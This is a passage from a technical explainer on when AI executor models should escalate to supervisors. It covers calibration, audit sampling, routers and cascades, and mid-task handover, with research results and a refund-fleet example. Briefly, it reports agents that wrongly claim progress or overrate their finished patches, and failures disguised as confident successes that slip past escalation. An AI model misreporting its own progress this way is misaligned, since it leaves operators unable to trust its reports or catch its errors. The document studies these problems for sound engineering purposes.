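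The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more often than not even if it were certain to be right. Thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger of two Qwen3.5 models had the higher threshold (81% compared with 56%), but among the GPT-5 models the smaller one did.

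DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated how accurate the models believed themselves to be by measuring how often each model escalated without the hint, then finding the stated accuracy at which it had escalated equally often. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but the average hid large errors in both directions. The estimate was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxic-comment condition. The method infers belief from behaviour, so it would also count a model as unsure if it escalated for some other reason.

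The researchers then tried to correct the models' choices. They set the penalty for an error at four times the penalty for an escalation, which makes 75% the right threshold, and counted how often each model chose correctly given the accuracy stated in the hint.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
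| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both the costs and time to reason about them. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less.

Fine-tuning worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. The trained model chose correctly in 100% of cases on all four tasks, including the film task, which was not in its training data. Rewording the costs lowered the score only once, to 98.3%. Without the hint, its score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy, usually a figure between 75% and 85%. At the four-to-one cost ratio, where the exact figure matters most, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught the model to apply a threshold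 but not to estimate its own accuracy. An operator who can supply a reliable accuracy for each case can apply the threshold with a line of ordinary code instead of a fine-tuned model.

### Confident errors lower the escalation rate

Shaikh simulated what happens when an executor's errors look like its successes. A cheap agent that would answer 60% of cases correctly on its own produces a doubt reading at each of 40 steps, and the readings are usually lower when it is going to succeed. The supervisor is right 90% of the time. Shaikh then gave some of the failing cases readings typical of success. As the share of failures disguised this way rose from 0 to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the escalation rate fell from 0.47 to 0.37.

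Failures make up 40% of cases, so disguising 30% of them affects 12% of all cases. Both falls occur because the agent now keeps most of these cases and gets them wrong, whereas the supervisor would have corrected nine in ten. Shaikh built this link into the simulation, so the size of the effect can't be used to predict its size in any real system, but the direction would be the same wherever failures start to look like successes.

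A fleet's escalation rate can be low because it is failing to recognize hard cases. Suppose the retailer has bought enough review capacity to escalate all 6,000 hard claims an hour, and a change in how customers word their complaints makes 1,000 of them look easy. The escalation rate drops from 10% to 8.3%, and the review bill falls by $400 an hour. But executors get 22% of those 1,000 claims wrong, which costs $4,400 an hour, whereas the supervisor's errors on them would have cost $600. Overall, the retailer is $3,400 an hour worse off, while its dashboard shows fewer escalations and lower spending.

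Raising the threshold is an expensive way to catch disguised claims, because it also sends the supervisor every easy claim with the same score. Detecting them requires a signal that doesn't depend on the executor's confidence, such as one from an outside check or a different model.

### Correcting the scale

To recalibrate a signal, an operator collects cases with known answers, records the executor's score on each, and works out how often the executor was right at each score. *Isotonic regression* estimates these success rates by assuming that a higher score never means a lower chance of success. Wherever a score has a lower observed success rate than the score just below it, the method merges the two groups of cases and gives both their combined rate. The table shows an invented example for the refund fleet.

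| Reported confidence | Claims checked | Right | Recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 390 | 78% |
| 95% | 500 | 440 | 87.5% |
| 96% | 500 | 435 | 87.5% |
| 99% | 1,500 | 1,470 | 98% |

Executors that reported 96% were right slightly less often than those that reported 95%, so the method merges the two groups. With a threshold of 95%, the fleet had been keeping claims from both groups. It should escalate them, because keeping one costs $2.50 on average and escalating one costs $1.00. An operator with fewer labelled cases can use *Platt scaling*, which fits a single S-shaped curve, or *temperature scaling*, which adjusts one number that makes all the model's probabilities more or less extreme. Neither can correct an irregular pattern.

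Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, recalibrated the signal of a small model that extracts camera settings from photo searches. The signal was the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each position. Kotte fitted the correction on 22,500 of 75,000 labelled queries. Isotonic regression cut the calibration error from 0.12 to 0.03, while temperature scaling cut it to 0.08. The cascade cost 31% less than using the large model for everything, at slightly lower accuracy. Kotte concludes that calibration deserves more engineering effort than tuning the threshold. But recalibration leaves the order of cases unchanged, apart from ties, so an operator could get the same savings by tuning a cut-off on the raw score. In practice, recalibration helps by letting the operator set the threshold directly from costs and change it when costs change, without retuning.

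A low calibration error also doesn't prove that the signal is useful. Shaikh shows that the extra loss from a poor estimate depends on how far it is from the best estimate the evidence allows, and that calibration error can be small even when this distance is large. The executors that report 96% on every claim are an example. Shaikh recommends optimizing the Brier score and using calibration error as a warning sign.

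### When the inputs change

A recalibration table records how often answers with each score were right on a particular mix of cases. If the mix changes, the same score can correspond to a different success rate. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, translated 3,000 mathematics problems from English into nine other languages and trained probes to predict whether a model would solve them. Probes trained on English still ranked problems usefully in the other languages, but their probabilities no longer matched the success rates. Spreading the same amount of training data over all ten languages cut the calibration error by 38% to 69%, depending on the model.

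Corrections trained into a model have the same limit. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), extra training reduced the calibration error of one confidence measure from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on familiar kinds of question. On unfamiliar kinds, the error fell from 30.5 to 18.2 points, which is about what it had been on familiar kinds before the extra training.

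Like an overall error cap, an overall calibration check can hide poor accuracy in one group. Suppose a new product line produces a fifth of the claims on which executors report 99% confidence. If they get 85% of those right and 98% of the others, their accuracy across both groups is 95.4%. That is just above the threshold, even though keeping a claim about the new product costs $3.00 on average and escalating it costs $1.00. The retailer should therefore check calibration separately for new products, languages and sales channels, and again after any rewrite of the executors' policy.

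### Auditing the decisions executors keep

For these checks, the retailer has to review a random sample of the decisions that executors didn't escalate, to find the ones they should have. Claims that the supervisor has already reviewed can't supply all the labels, because they are the ones on which executors were unsure. Customers who were wrongly refused may complain, but those who received undeserved refunds probably won't.

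If a share e of kept decisions is wrong, the chance that n random reviews include at least one error is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. For this to reach 95%, n must be at least

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e),

or roughly 3/e when e is small. Suppose executors report an average of 99.5% on their most confident claims. If that is accurate, 0.5% of those decisions are wrong, and it takes about 600 reviews to have a 95% chance of seeing one error. Equally, if 600 reviews find no errors, the retailer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.5%.

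Estimating the error rate takes far more reviews than detecting an error. At an error rate of 0.5%, 600 reviews find three errors on average, and a sample with exactly three is compatible with any rate from about 0.1% to 1.5%. Estimating the rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 19,000 reviews.

These figures assume that the reviewer is always right. Suppose instead that the retailer uses the supervisor, which is right 97% of the time. Among 600 kept decisions with three errors, it would correctly object to about three and wrongly object to about 18. An operator who took all 21 objections as errors would put the error rate at 3.5%, seven times the true figure. If the reviewer catches a share s of errors and wrongly objects to a share f of correct decisions, then

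estimated error rate = (share objected to − f)/(s − f).

With s at 97% and f at 3%, the formula recovers the error rate of 0.5%. But when errors are rare, the estimate is very sensitive to f. If the supervisor actually objects to 2.5% of correct decisions and the operator assumes 3%, the estimate is slightly below zero. It is safer to have an employee settle the 21 disagreements.

That procedure finds missed escalations but not errors that the supervisor shares with the executors. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrate less accurate models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. They advise checking each pairing of judge and model against known answers. Shared errors still cost $20 each. To find them, an employee also has to check a random sample of the decisions on which executor and supervisor agree, preferably without seeing their answer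 first.

An operator can get more from a limited number of reviews by sampling some groups more heavily. Suppose executors escalate the hard claims and keep 54,000 others an hour. Half of these have confidence just above the threshold and a 3.5% error rate, and the other half have high confidence and a 0.5% error rate. The retailer reviews 800 decisions from the first half and 200 from the second, and finds 28 errors and one error. The raw error rate of 2.9% is too high because the sample contains too many doubtful claims. Each review in the doubtful half represents 27,000/800, or 33.75, decisions, and each review in the confident half represents 135. Weighted this way, the errors come to 945 and 135, a total of 1,080, or 2% of kept decisions.

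Sampling more heavily near the threshold shows whether the threshold is in the right place, but it leaves few reviews for the confident half, where the disguised failures are. If the error rate there tripled to 1.5%, 200 reviews would find three errors on average instead of one, a difference that chance could easily produce. The retailer should set a minimum for the confident half, such as the 600 reviews calculated above, before adding more near the threshold. Every kept decision also needs a known, nonzero chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for a group that nobody samples.

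## Escalating before or after an attempt: routers and cascades

Most signals of uncertainty are available only after an executor has attempted the case. A cascade waits for them, so its cost includes the executor's attempt even when the result is discarded. A router chooses a model from the case alone, so its cost includes only one model's attempt, but it has less information.

### How rates multiply along a cascade

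In Viola and Jones's face detector, a window of the image counts as a face only if it passes every stage, so the pass rates multiply. Suppose each of ten stages keeps 99% of the faces that reach it and passes 30% of the other windows. The whole cascade then keeps

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904,

or about 90% of faces, and passes

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006,

or about 6 in a million windows without a face. It is also fast, because the average window without a face goes through only 1.4 stages.

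These rates have to be measured on the windows that reach each stage. Windows that the first stage wrongly passes are harder than average, and a second copy of that stage would reject none of them. Viola and Jones therefore trained each new stage on the windows that earlier stages had wrongly passed.

Later stages can remove false alarms, but they can't recover a face that an earlier stage rejected. If the first of ten stages kept only 90% of faces and each of the other nine kept 99%, the cascade would find 82%, and improving the later stages could not raise that above 90%. To lose only 1% of faces overall, a ten-stage cascade has to keep 99.9% at each stage.

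In a cascade of language models, later stages can't correct a wrong answer that an early model returns without escalating. Suppose the retailer puts an even smaller model in front of its executors, and this model settles 30,000 claims an hour with a 1% error rate. Its 300 errors each hour never reach the executors or the supervisor, so even a perfect supervisor couldn't correct them.

### Cascades and routers for language models

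*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) describes an early cascade of commercial language models, whose prices at the time differed by up to about 100 times. A small trained model reads each question and answer and scores the answer's reliability. If the score is below a threshold, the cascade calls the next model. An optimiser chooses the models, their order and the thresholds to fit a budget. Moslem and Kelleher point out that the resulting list of models is the same for every query.

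One test was to tell from financial headlines which way the gold price was moving. The cascade first called a small model, GPT-J, and kept its answer if the score was above 0.96. Otherwise it tried another small model, J1-L, with a threshold of 0.37, and if that answer was rejected too, it called GPT-4. The thresholds probably differ so much because rejecting GPT-J's answer leads to another cheap call, while rejecting J1-L's leads to an expensive one. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. It could beat GPT-4 because GPT-J was right and GPT-4 wrong on about 6% of headlines. In the best case, Chen and colleagues matched the best single model for 98% less.

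In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained routers to choose between GPT-4 and the much cheaper Mixtral 8x7B from the question alone. They used about 65,000 votes in which people had compared answers from two anonymous models. A router learns from these votes to estimate the chance that the stronger model's answer would win, and it sends the question to GPT-4 if that chance reaches a threshold. The router therefore estimates the quality of the cheap model's answer only relative to the stronger model's.

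After further training on comparisons judged by GPT-4, the best router closed half the quality gap on a set of open-ended questions by sending 13% of them to GPT-4. Random routing had to send 49% to achieve the same result. The paper's headline saving of 3.66 times is the ratio of those percentages, so it measures the saving over random routing rather than over using GPT-4 for every question.

The routers did badly on unfamiliar material. When trained only on the votes, all four designs did worse than random routing on school mathematics and about as well as random routing on exam questions. Adding about 1,500 labelled exam questions to the training data let the best router close half the performance gap between the two models by sending 35% of exam questions to GPT-4 instead of 45%.

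### What the extra attempt costs

Let c be the cost of an executor's attempt, C the cost of the supervisor and r the escalation rate. A cascade costs c + rC per case, so it is cheaper than sending everything to the supervisor only if

r < 1 − c/C.

A router costs (1 − r)c + rC, plus its own running cost, which is usually small. Ong and colleagues found that their most expensive router added at most 0.4% to the cost of GPT-4. Ignoring that running cost, a cascade costs rc more than a router at the same escalation rate. The table gives costs as a share of C when 30% of cases go to the supervisor.

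| Executor's cost, c/C | Cascade saves money if r is below | Cost of cascade | Cost of router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 96% | 34% | 33% |
| 25% | 75% | 55% | 48% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| 80% | 20% | 110% | 86% |

Operators should calculate c/C from the cost of finished tasks, because list prices don't account for how much text each model generates. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 large models on ten test sets. DeepSeek-R1's price per output token was about a fifth of GPT-5's, but its total bill was 47% of GPT-5's because it generated more text. A cascade from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5 would therefore save money only if it escalated fewer than 53% of tasks, whereas a calculation from output prices would put the limit at 79%.

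Suppose an executor's attempt in the refund fleet costs one cent. A supervisor review costs 40 cents, so a cascade has lower computing costs than sending every claim to the supervisor if it escalates fewer than 97.5% of them. If the cascade escalates exactly the 6,000 hard claims an hour, a router that sent those claims straight to the supervisor would save $60 an hour by skipping the executors' attempts.

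But the router would have to find those claims from their text alone. Each hard claim it leaves with an executor costs an extra $3.40 on average, and each easy claim it sends to the supervisor instead costs an extra 60 cents, so each swap costs $4 on average. If the router makes 2,000 swaps, the retailer loses $8,000 an hour to save $60. The router is worth using only if it makes fewer than 15 swaps among 6,000 claims.

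A router makes more sense when attempts are expensive or slow. On a test of customer-service agents, Li and colleagues estimated response times of 262 seconds for one Qwen model and 32 seconds for GLM-4.6, although the two had similar costs and accuracy. With the Qwen model as executor, every escalated task would wait more than four minutes before the supervisor started. Attempts that change something in the world, such as sending an email, have further drawbacks that a router avoids.

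### Combining the two

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, worked out the conditions under which each method pays. Their optimal router estimates how well each model would do on a query and what it would cost, then picks the model with the highest value of

quality − λ × cost,

where λ is larger when the budget is tighter. They treat a cascade as a series of such choices. After each answer, the system updates its estimates and decides whether to stop or pay for another model. This is worthwhile only if seeing an answer makes the estimates much better. Otherwise the system should pick a model at the start and keep its answer.

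Their combined method, *cascade routing*, can start with any model, skip models and return to a cheaper one. They compared the methods by average quality over a range of budgets. One test had ten models fix bugs in real software, and the other had models specialising in mathematics or code answer questions from both fields.

| Method | Software repair | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing models without reading the query | 40.5 | 45.2 |
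| Router | 40.5 | 58.2 |
| Cascade with a fixed threshold | 38.5 | 47.0 |
| Optimised cascade | 53.2 | 48.7 |
| Cascade routing | 54.2 | 58.2 |

In the software test, the system could check each repair by running the benchmark's own tests. Routing gained nothing because the description of a fault gave little indication of which model would fix it. The fixed-threshold cascade also did badly. The tests return only pass or fail, so any useful threshold makes the cascade keep trying models until a repair passes, even on faults that none of them can fix. The optimised cascade can stop when another attempt looks unlikely to help.

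In the mathematics and code test, the system had access to each question's field and could choose the right specialist at the start, so seeing the answers added little.

Few deployed systems have such good information. When Dekoninck and colleagues estimated quality from token probabilities instead, cascade routing's advantage shrank to at most about 1.2 points. An operator with a reliable check on finished work, such as a test suite, therefore has a much stronger case for a cascade than one who can rely only on the executor's confidence.

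### How often routers beat simple baselines

The simplest baseline is to use the best single model for every query. Li and colleagues tested five routers on a pool of 20 small models, and *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores. The best single model scored 68.0. Four routers beat it by 2.3 to 3.9 points, and the fifth scored 6.7 points below it. An oracle router, which picks a model that answers correctly whenever the pool has one, would have scored 91.6.

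In the tests with larger models, which also measured cost, GPT-5 was the best single model. The best router either improved on GPT-5's accuracy by up to 4% or matched it at 31.7% lower cost. This router sorts queries into 64 groups by similarity of wording and chooses a model based on each model's record on the group, without training a neural network. Several other routers failed to beat GPT-5, and the FrugalGPT method struggled to save money without losing accuracy. OpenRouter's commercial router was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was one of its options.

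New routers tend to do well in the papers that introduce them. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025), always using the largest model scored 70.9, which beat two published routers (63.7 and 65.4) but not the paper's own (73.6). In *The Routing Plateau* (2026), Lu, Zhang and colleagues ran 21 routers under the same conditions on five benchmarks, and the top five had average scores within 0.22 points of one another. One of those five simply finds the most similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them.

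Even the best configurations scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle. No real router could fully close that gap, because the oracle chooses after seeing which answers are right. But Lu and colleagues found that the routers had mostly learned which models are good overall. Queries that few models could answer made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark and accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap. Ten times as much training data, a larger text encoder and further training raised accuracy by only 1.24 points. The researchers suggest giving routers evidence from an attempt, such as part of a model's answer, which would make them more like cascades.

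*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings, using newer models. Its baseline sends each query at random to either Gemini 3.7 Flash or the much more expensive Opus 5, in proportions that match the router's total cost. No router beat it. The shortfalls ranged from 1.0 to 10.5 points, and only the smallest could plausibly be due to chance. The routers still failed to beat the random baseline when it used only models available to each router.

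The routers showed little tendency to send harder queries to stronger models. Wang and colleagues consider this a fault, but they show that the usual scoring by accuracy and cost encourages it. In their model, a language model of ability θ answers a query of difficulty d correctly with probability σ(θ − d), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Moving the query from a model of ability θ₂ to one of ability θ₁ raises the chance of success by

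σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d).

When the two models have abilities of 2 and 0, escalating raises the chance of success by 46 percentage points at a difficulty of 1, but by only 4 points at −3, where both nearly always succeed, and at 5, where both nearly always fail. In their data, escalating queries between the 60th and 80th percentiles of difficulty raised accuracy by 6.3 points more than escalating the hardest fifth.

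They would still send the hardest queries to the stronger model because they think users would want it to try. An operator who loses money only on wrong answers doesn't have that reason and may do better to stop instead of escalating, as with the retailer's blurred photograph.

### Routing in deployed products

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a built-in router that directed queries to different OpenAI models. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with other routers on 8,400 questions. GPT-5 was more accurate but cost much more, which the paper attributes to its being limited to OpenAI's models. It did not come first in the paper's combined ranking, even though cost had only a tenth of the weight of accuracy.

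Other products leave the choice to the user. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes a tool for office work whose default model, when the guide came out, was the mid-range Claude Sonnet 5. Users had to select the stronger Fable 5 themselves, and the guide recommends saving it for complex or ambiguous projects and work where mistakes would have serious consequences.

Fable 5 also hands over some requests automatically, but to a less capable model, for safety. Anthropic launched it in June 2026 with classifiers that flag requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The share of individual requests may differ.

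Unlike in an ordinary escalation, the danger here is a correct answer that helps someone carry out an attack, and a handover gives a legitimate user a weaker answer. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously and accepted that they would flag harmless requests, much as the first stage of a face detector lets through many empty windows to avoid missing a face. If 4% of sessions triggered a handover and one session in a thousand involved misuse, at least 39 of every 40 flagged sessions would be harmless.

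A false alarm can also affect more than one answer. According to Anthropic, a Cowork chat stays with Opus 4.8 after a handover, and the user has to start a new chat to return to Fable 5.

### Using one good model for everything

A single model needs no router, no threshold and no labelled cases to calibrate an uncertainty signal. It can also be cheaper, especially when the cheap model is nearly as good as the expensive one. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less. If C is the cost of one Opus 5 query, using Opus 5 for every query would cost 0.96C more per query and prevent 0.016 errors, or 60C for each error prevented.

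At 40 cents a review, the retailer would spend $24 to prevent a $20 error. With models like these, the retailer should use the cheap one for every claim unless it can identify the claims on which the stronger one has a much larger advantage. Wang and colleagues built a router that chooses between these two models by predicting difficulty, but it was no more accurate than random routing at the same cost.

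Using only the expensive model can also be the right choice. This is likely when an executor's attempt costs nearly as much as the supervisor's, or when executors would escalate most cases anyway. It may also be right when accuracy matters more than cost and the available routers can't match the best model. Several of the routers that Li and colleagues compared with GPT-5 did not match it.

Escalation suits the refund fleet as it stands. If the executors can identify the hard claims, escalating only those claims costs $27,600 an hour, well below the cost of using either the executors or the supervisor alone.

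That advantage would disappear if the executors improved enough. Suppose a new model gets 95% of hard claims and 99% of easy ones right. Keeping a hard claim would then cost $1.00 on average, the same as escalating it, and the fleet would cost $16,800 an hour with or without the supervisor.

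## Escalating during a task and handing over control

A router decides whether to escalate before the executor starts, and a cascade decides after it finishes. A long task can also be escalated partway through. For example, a coding agent that has spent an hour in the wrong file can hand over instead of completing an attempt that will probably fail. This avoids the time and compute the rest of the attempt would take, but the executor has to decide with less evidence than a finished answer would provide, and the supervisor has to take on a half-done task.

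### When to stop and escalate

Shaikh treats the decision as an *optimal stopping* problem, in which someone gathering evidence must choose when to stop and act. The executor keeps a running estimate of its chance of finishing with the right answer, and after each step it either continues or escalates. The estimate starts at the executor's usual success rate. Each new signal, such as an improbable token, then updates it by Bayes' rule:

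new odds of success = old odds × (frequency of the signal in successful attempts / its frequency in failed attempts).

An executor that succeeds 60% of the time starts with odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. A signal twice as common in failed attempts as in successful ones halves the odds to 0.75, which is a 43% chance of success. The operator learns these frequencies from past attempts with known outcomes. The calculation assumes that signals are independent among attempts with the same outcome. But doubtful tokens tend to come in runs, so the calculation counts some evidence twice and makes the estimate too extreme. When Shaikh simulated correlated signals, total costs were only about 3% higher than with independent ones.

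The simplest stopping rule compares escalating now with finishing the attempt and keeping the answer. If finishing would cost a further R, the escalation threshold rises from q − g/L to

q − g/L + R/L.

R shrinks as the work proceeds, so this threshold is highest at the start. But the comparison leaves out the executor's option to take one more step and then decide.

Suppose a refund executor estimates a 90% chance that its provisional answer to a claim is right. That is below the fleet's threshold of 95%, and escalating costs $1.00 on average. The executor could first look up the courier's record for one cent. Four times in five, the record supports the answer and raises the estimate to 99%. Otherwise it contradicts the answer and lowers the estimate to 54%. Looking first reduces the expected cost to 37 cents: one cent for the lookup, 16 cents for errors on claims the executor keeps, and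 20 cents for claims it escalates. If the lookup cost $1.00, the executor should escalate immediately.

The average estimate after the lookup is still 90%. Shaikh proves that any correct estimate stays the same on average after new evidence. If an executor's confidence would rise on average after the next piece of evidence, it should already be higher. Waiting is valuable because the evidence can change the decision.

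Shaikh finds the best threshold for each step by working backwards from the last. At the last step no more evidence can arrive, so the threshold is q − g/L. At each earlier step, the executor compares the loss from escalating with the loss from taking one more step plus the expected loss from choosing well afterwards. In Shaikh's 40-step simulation, the loss from each step was 0.2% of the loss from an error. The best threshold started at 2% and rose gradually to 8%, so early in the task the executor escalated only when it was almost certain to fail. At the final step the threshold jumped to 75%. When Shaikh made the loss from each step ten times as large, the threshold was close to 100% for the first 20 steps, fell to about 20% near step 37 and then rose again.

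The table compares several rules in the original simulation, with computing costs as a share of the cost of an error.

| Rule | Accuracy | Computing cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 60.1% | 8.0% |
| Supervisor alone | 90.1% | 15.0% |
| Escalate when cheaper than finishing | 93.4% | 12.9% |
| Finish every attempt, then decide | 95.9% | 14.0% |
| One tuned threshold throughout | 95.8% | 11.1% |
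| Best threshold for each step | 96.0% | 11.1% |

The rule that ignores later evidence escalated 62% of cases at the first step. A single threshold did almost as well as the full schedule, so an operator with enough past cases to tune a threshold may not need the schedule. The mixed rules outperformed the supervisor largely because the simulated supervisor is equally accurate on easy and hard cases.

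### A test on code

Shaikh also tried mid-answer escalation with real models. The executor was a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, the supervisor had 7 billion, and the benchmark was 257 short programming tasks with automatic tests. The executor solved 62.3% of the tasks and the supervisor 80.9%. The supervisor solved 54 of the executor's 97 failures, so escalating exactly those 54 would have reached 83.3%, the highest score any escalation rule could have achieved with this pair.

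The running estimate averaged the uncertainty of all the tokens so far. The latest token alone would have been a poor guide, because the gap in uncertainty between failed and successful attempts disappeared and briefly reversed between about a quarter and halfway through an answer. The average still included the evidence from earlier tokens. Its AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of an answer, barely better than guessing, to 0.76 at the end.

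Shaikh compared two ways of reaching about 75% accuracy. The first let the small model finish every answer, then escalated the least confident ones, and generated 21,273 tokens. The second escalated as soon as the confidence estimate fell below a fixed threshold, and generated 14,841 tokens, or 30.2% fewer. It escalated 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer. Stopping those answers early saved so many tokens that the total was slightly lower than when the small model works alone.

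That last comparison makes the method look better than it is, because a token from the larger model takes nearly five times as much computation. The mixed system uses considerably more computation than the small model alone. The experiment also didn't test the handover. The large model attempted every task once, and Shaikh used that attempt wherever the small model had stopped, so the large model never had to continue unfinished work. The results come from one pair of models, one benchmark and one run, with a constant threshold instead of the schedule that the theory recommends.

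Stopping early saves the refund fleet little, since a whole attempt costs one cent. Mid-task escalation matters more when attempts take hours or when the supervisor couldn't undo the next step.

### Letting the executor judge its own progress

*AgentCollab* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the numerical estimate with a yes-or-no check. A large model starts the task and sets the overall plan, then a small model takes over as the executor. At every step, the executor answers whether its latest work has made meaningful progress towards the goal. If it answers no, the large model takes control for a limited number of steps. The method needs no training and no access to token probabilities.

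The researchers tested it in two existing agent systems, DDV2 and WebSailor. The table shows accuracy on 289 web-research questions in Chinese and 866 difficult mathematics questions, along with speed relative to the large model working alone.

| System and task | Small model | Large model | AgentCollab | Speed of AgentCollab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDV2, web research | 18.3% | 34.6% | 33.9% | 1.36 times |
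| DDV2, mathematics | 8.0% | 23.3% | 21.1% | 2.31 times |
| WebSailor, web research | 14.2% | 25.5% | 22.5% | 1.50 times |
| WebSailor, mathematics | 11.3% | 14.0% | 13.3% | 1.29 times |

AgentCollab came close to the large model's accuracy in less time, although the comparison measured waiting time, not money. It also did better than fixed divisions of labour. On the DDV2 web questions, accuracy was 24.6% when the large model only planned and 27.3% when it only carried out the searches, so a good plan was evidently not enough when a weak model had to carry it out.

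Gao and colleagues report that DDV2 wrongly claimed progress in about 3% of checks and WebSailor in about 7%, and that more than 95% of these mistakes were corrected at the next step. By contrast, the coding agents studied by Kaddour and colleagues greatly overestimated their finished patches. The two studies tested different judgements. An agent may notice that a search has turned up nothing new and still not notice that its final answer is wrong. An executor that makes steady progress towards a wrong answer would pass every check and never escalate.

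Checking less often saved little time. Checking every five steps instead of every step raised DDV2's speed from 1.36 to 1.43 times the large model's, but lowered its accuracy from 33.9% to 31.8%. WebSailor's accuracy fell by 3.1 points. The small model had more time to pursue unproductive searches before any intervention.

A yes-or-no check also produces no probability to compare with a threshold calculated from costs. If errors become twice as expensive, the operator of a system like AgentCollab can adjust only the wording of the question, the frequency of checks and the length of each takeover. Failed tasks in the study tended to be longer and to rely more on the large model, so such a system also needs a point at which it abandons a task.

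### Consulting an adviser

Anthropic's adviser tool leaves the executor in charge and lets it consult a stronger model during the task. In the company's tests on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming problems in nine languages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as adviser scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. But the comparison doesn't isolate the adviser's effect, because Sonnet used extended reasoning only when it worked alone, and used a prompt that Anthropic recommends for coding only when it had the adviser. Either difference could have affected both the score and the cost.

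The test with Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, better isolates the adviser's effect because extended reasoning was off in both runs and neither used the special prompt. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus as adviser. The pair cost more than Haiku alone but 85% less than Sonnet alone, which scored about 58%.

Newer models can fill both roles. Anthropic's *顧問工具*, a Chinese-language guide to the adviser tool, recommends Claude Fable 5.2 as the adviser for the largest gain in quality. It also warns that the benefit shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the adviser's, and that the tool is a poor fit for single questions, which leave nothing to plan. Most refund claims are more like single questions than long projects.

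Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* suggests consulting the adviser before committing to an approach, when an error keeps recurring, and before declaring a task complete. An operator can include this advice in the executor's instructions to prompt it to consult the adviser at least once, even when it is confident.

Separate research supports the general arrangement but does not replicate Anthropic's figures. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) presents a method that learns when an executor should consult an adviser, using rules that people can inspect and one setting that controls how readily it asks. Across three benchmarks, the method closed 44% to 81% of the performance gap between executor and adviser at less than half the cost of the adviser alone. The paper's failure analysis showed that executors did not always use the advice well.

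To find such failures, an operator has to read the advice and compare it with what the executor did next. The operator can't do this when Opus 5 is the adviser because, according to Anthropic's documentation, its advice reaches the operator's software in encrypted form that only the executor can use. An operator who wants to read the advice has to choose an adviser such as Opus 4.8, which returns plain text.

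### What to pass on, and who acts

Two different models can't read each other's internal state, so Shaikh's method passes on text: the task, the reasoning so far, the tools used and their results, and any evidence found. The supervisor has to read all of it, so g should include the cost of that reading. If a long history raises the cost of a refund review from 40 to 80 cents, the escalation threshold falls from 95% to 93%.

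The most important part of the handover is a list of what the executor has already done. If it has told a customer the money is on its way, or has paid half of it, a supervisor that doesn't know this may contradict the promise or pay twice. The executor's provisional conclusion is less clearly useful, because it may save the supervisor time but may also lead it to repeat the executor's mistakes, and models already share many errors. The retailer could test this by sending a sample of claims to the supervisor both with and without the conclusion.

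The supervisor can then either give advice or take control. Advice costs less because the executor still does the remaining work. Anthropic's adviser, for example, typically writes only 400 to 700 tokens. Poor results from using a large model only for planning suggest that taking control makes more sense when the executor can't follow the advice.

Companies working on self-driving vehicles differ on whether remote staff can take control or only give advice. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven of these companies how their remote staff assist the vehicles. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, replied that staff at the trucking company Aurora can offer information or advice but can't drive a truck. Most of the other companies described similar limits. Tesla wrote that its staff may drive a car as a last resort, but they can take control only when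 it is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can't drive it faster than 10 miles an hour.

Advice is of limited use when a vehicle has to move at once. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. A police officer got in and drove the car out of the way. Waymo said the episode lasted under three minutes, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), and the ambulance took another route. Waymo has a tool that lets trained staff move a stopped car at 2 miles an hour, but only onto the shoulder of a high-speed road. As of February 2026, staff had never used it outside training.

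### Waiting for an answer

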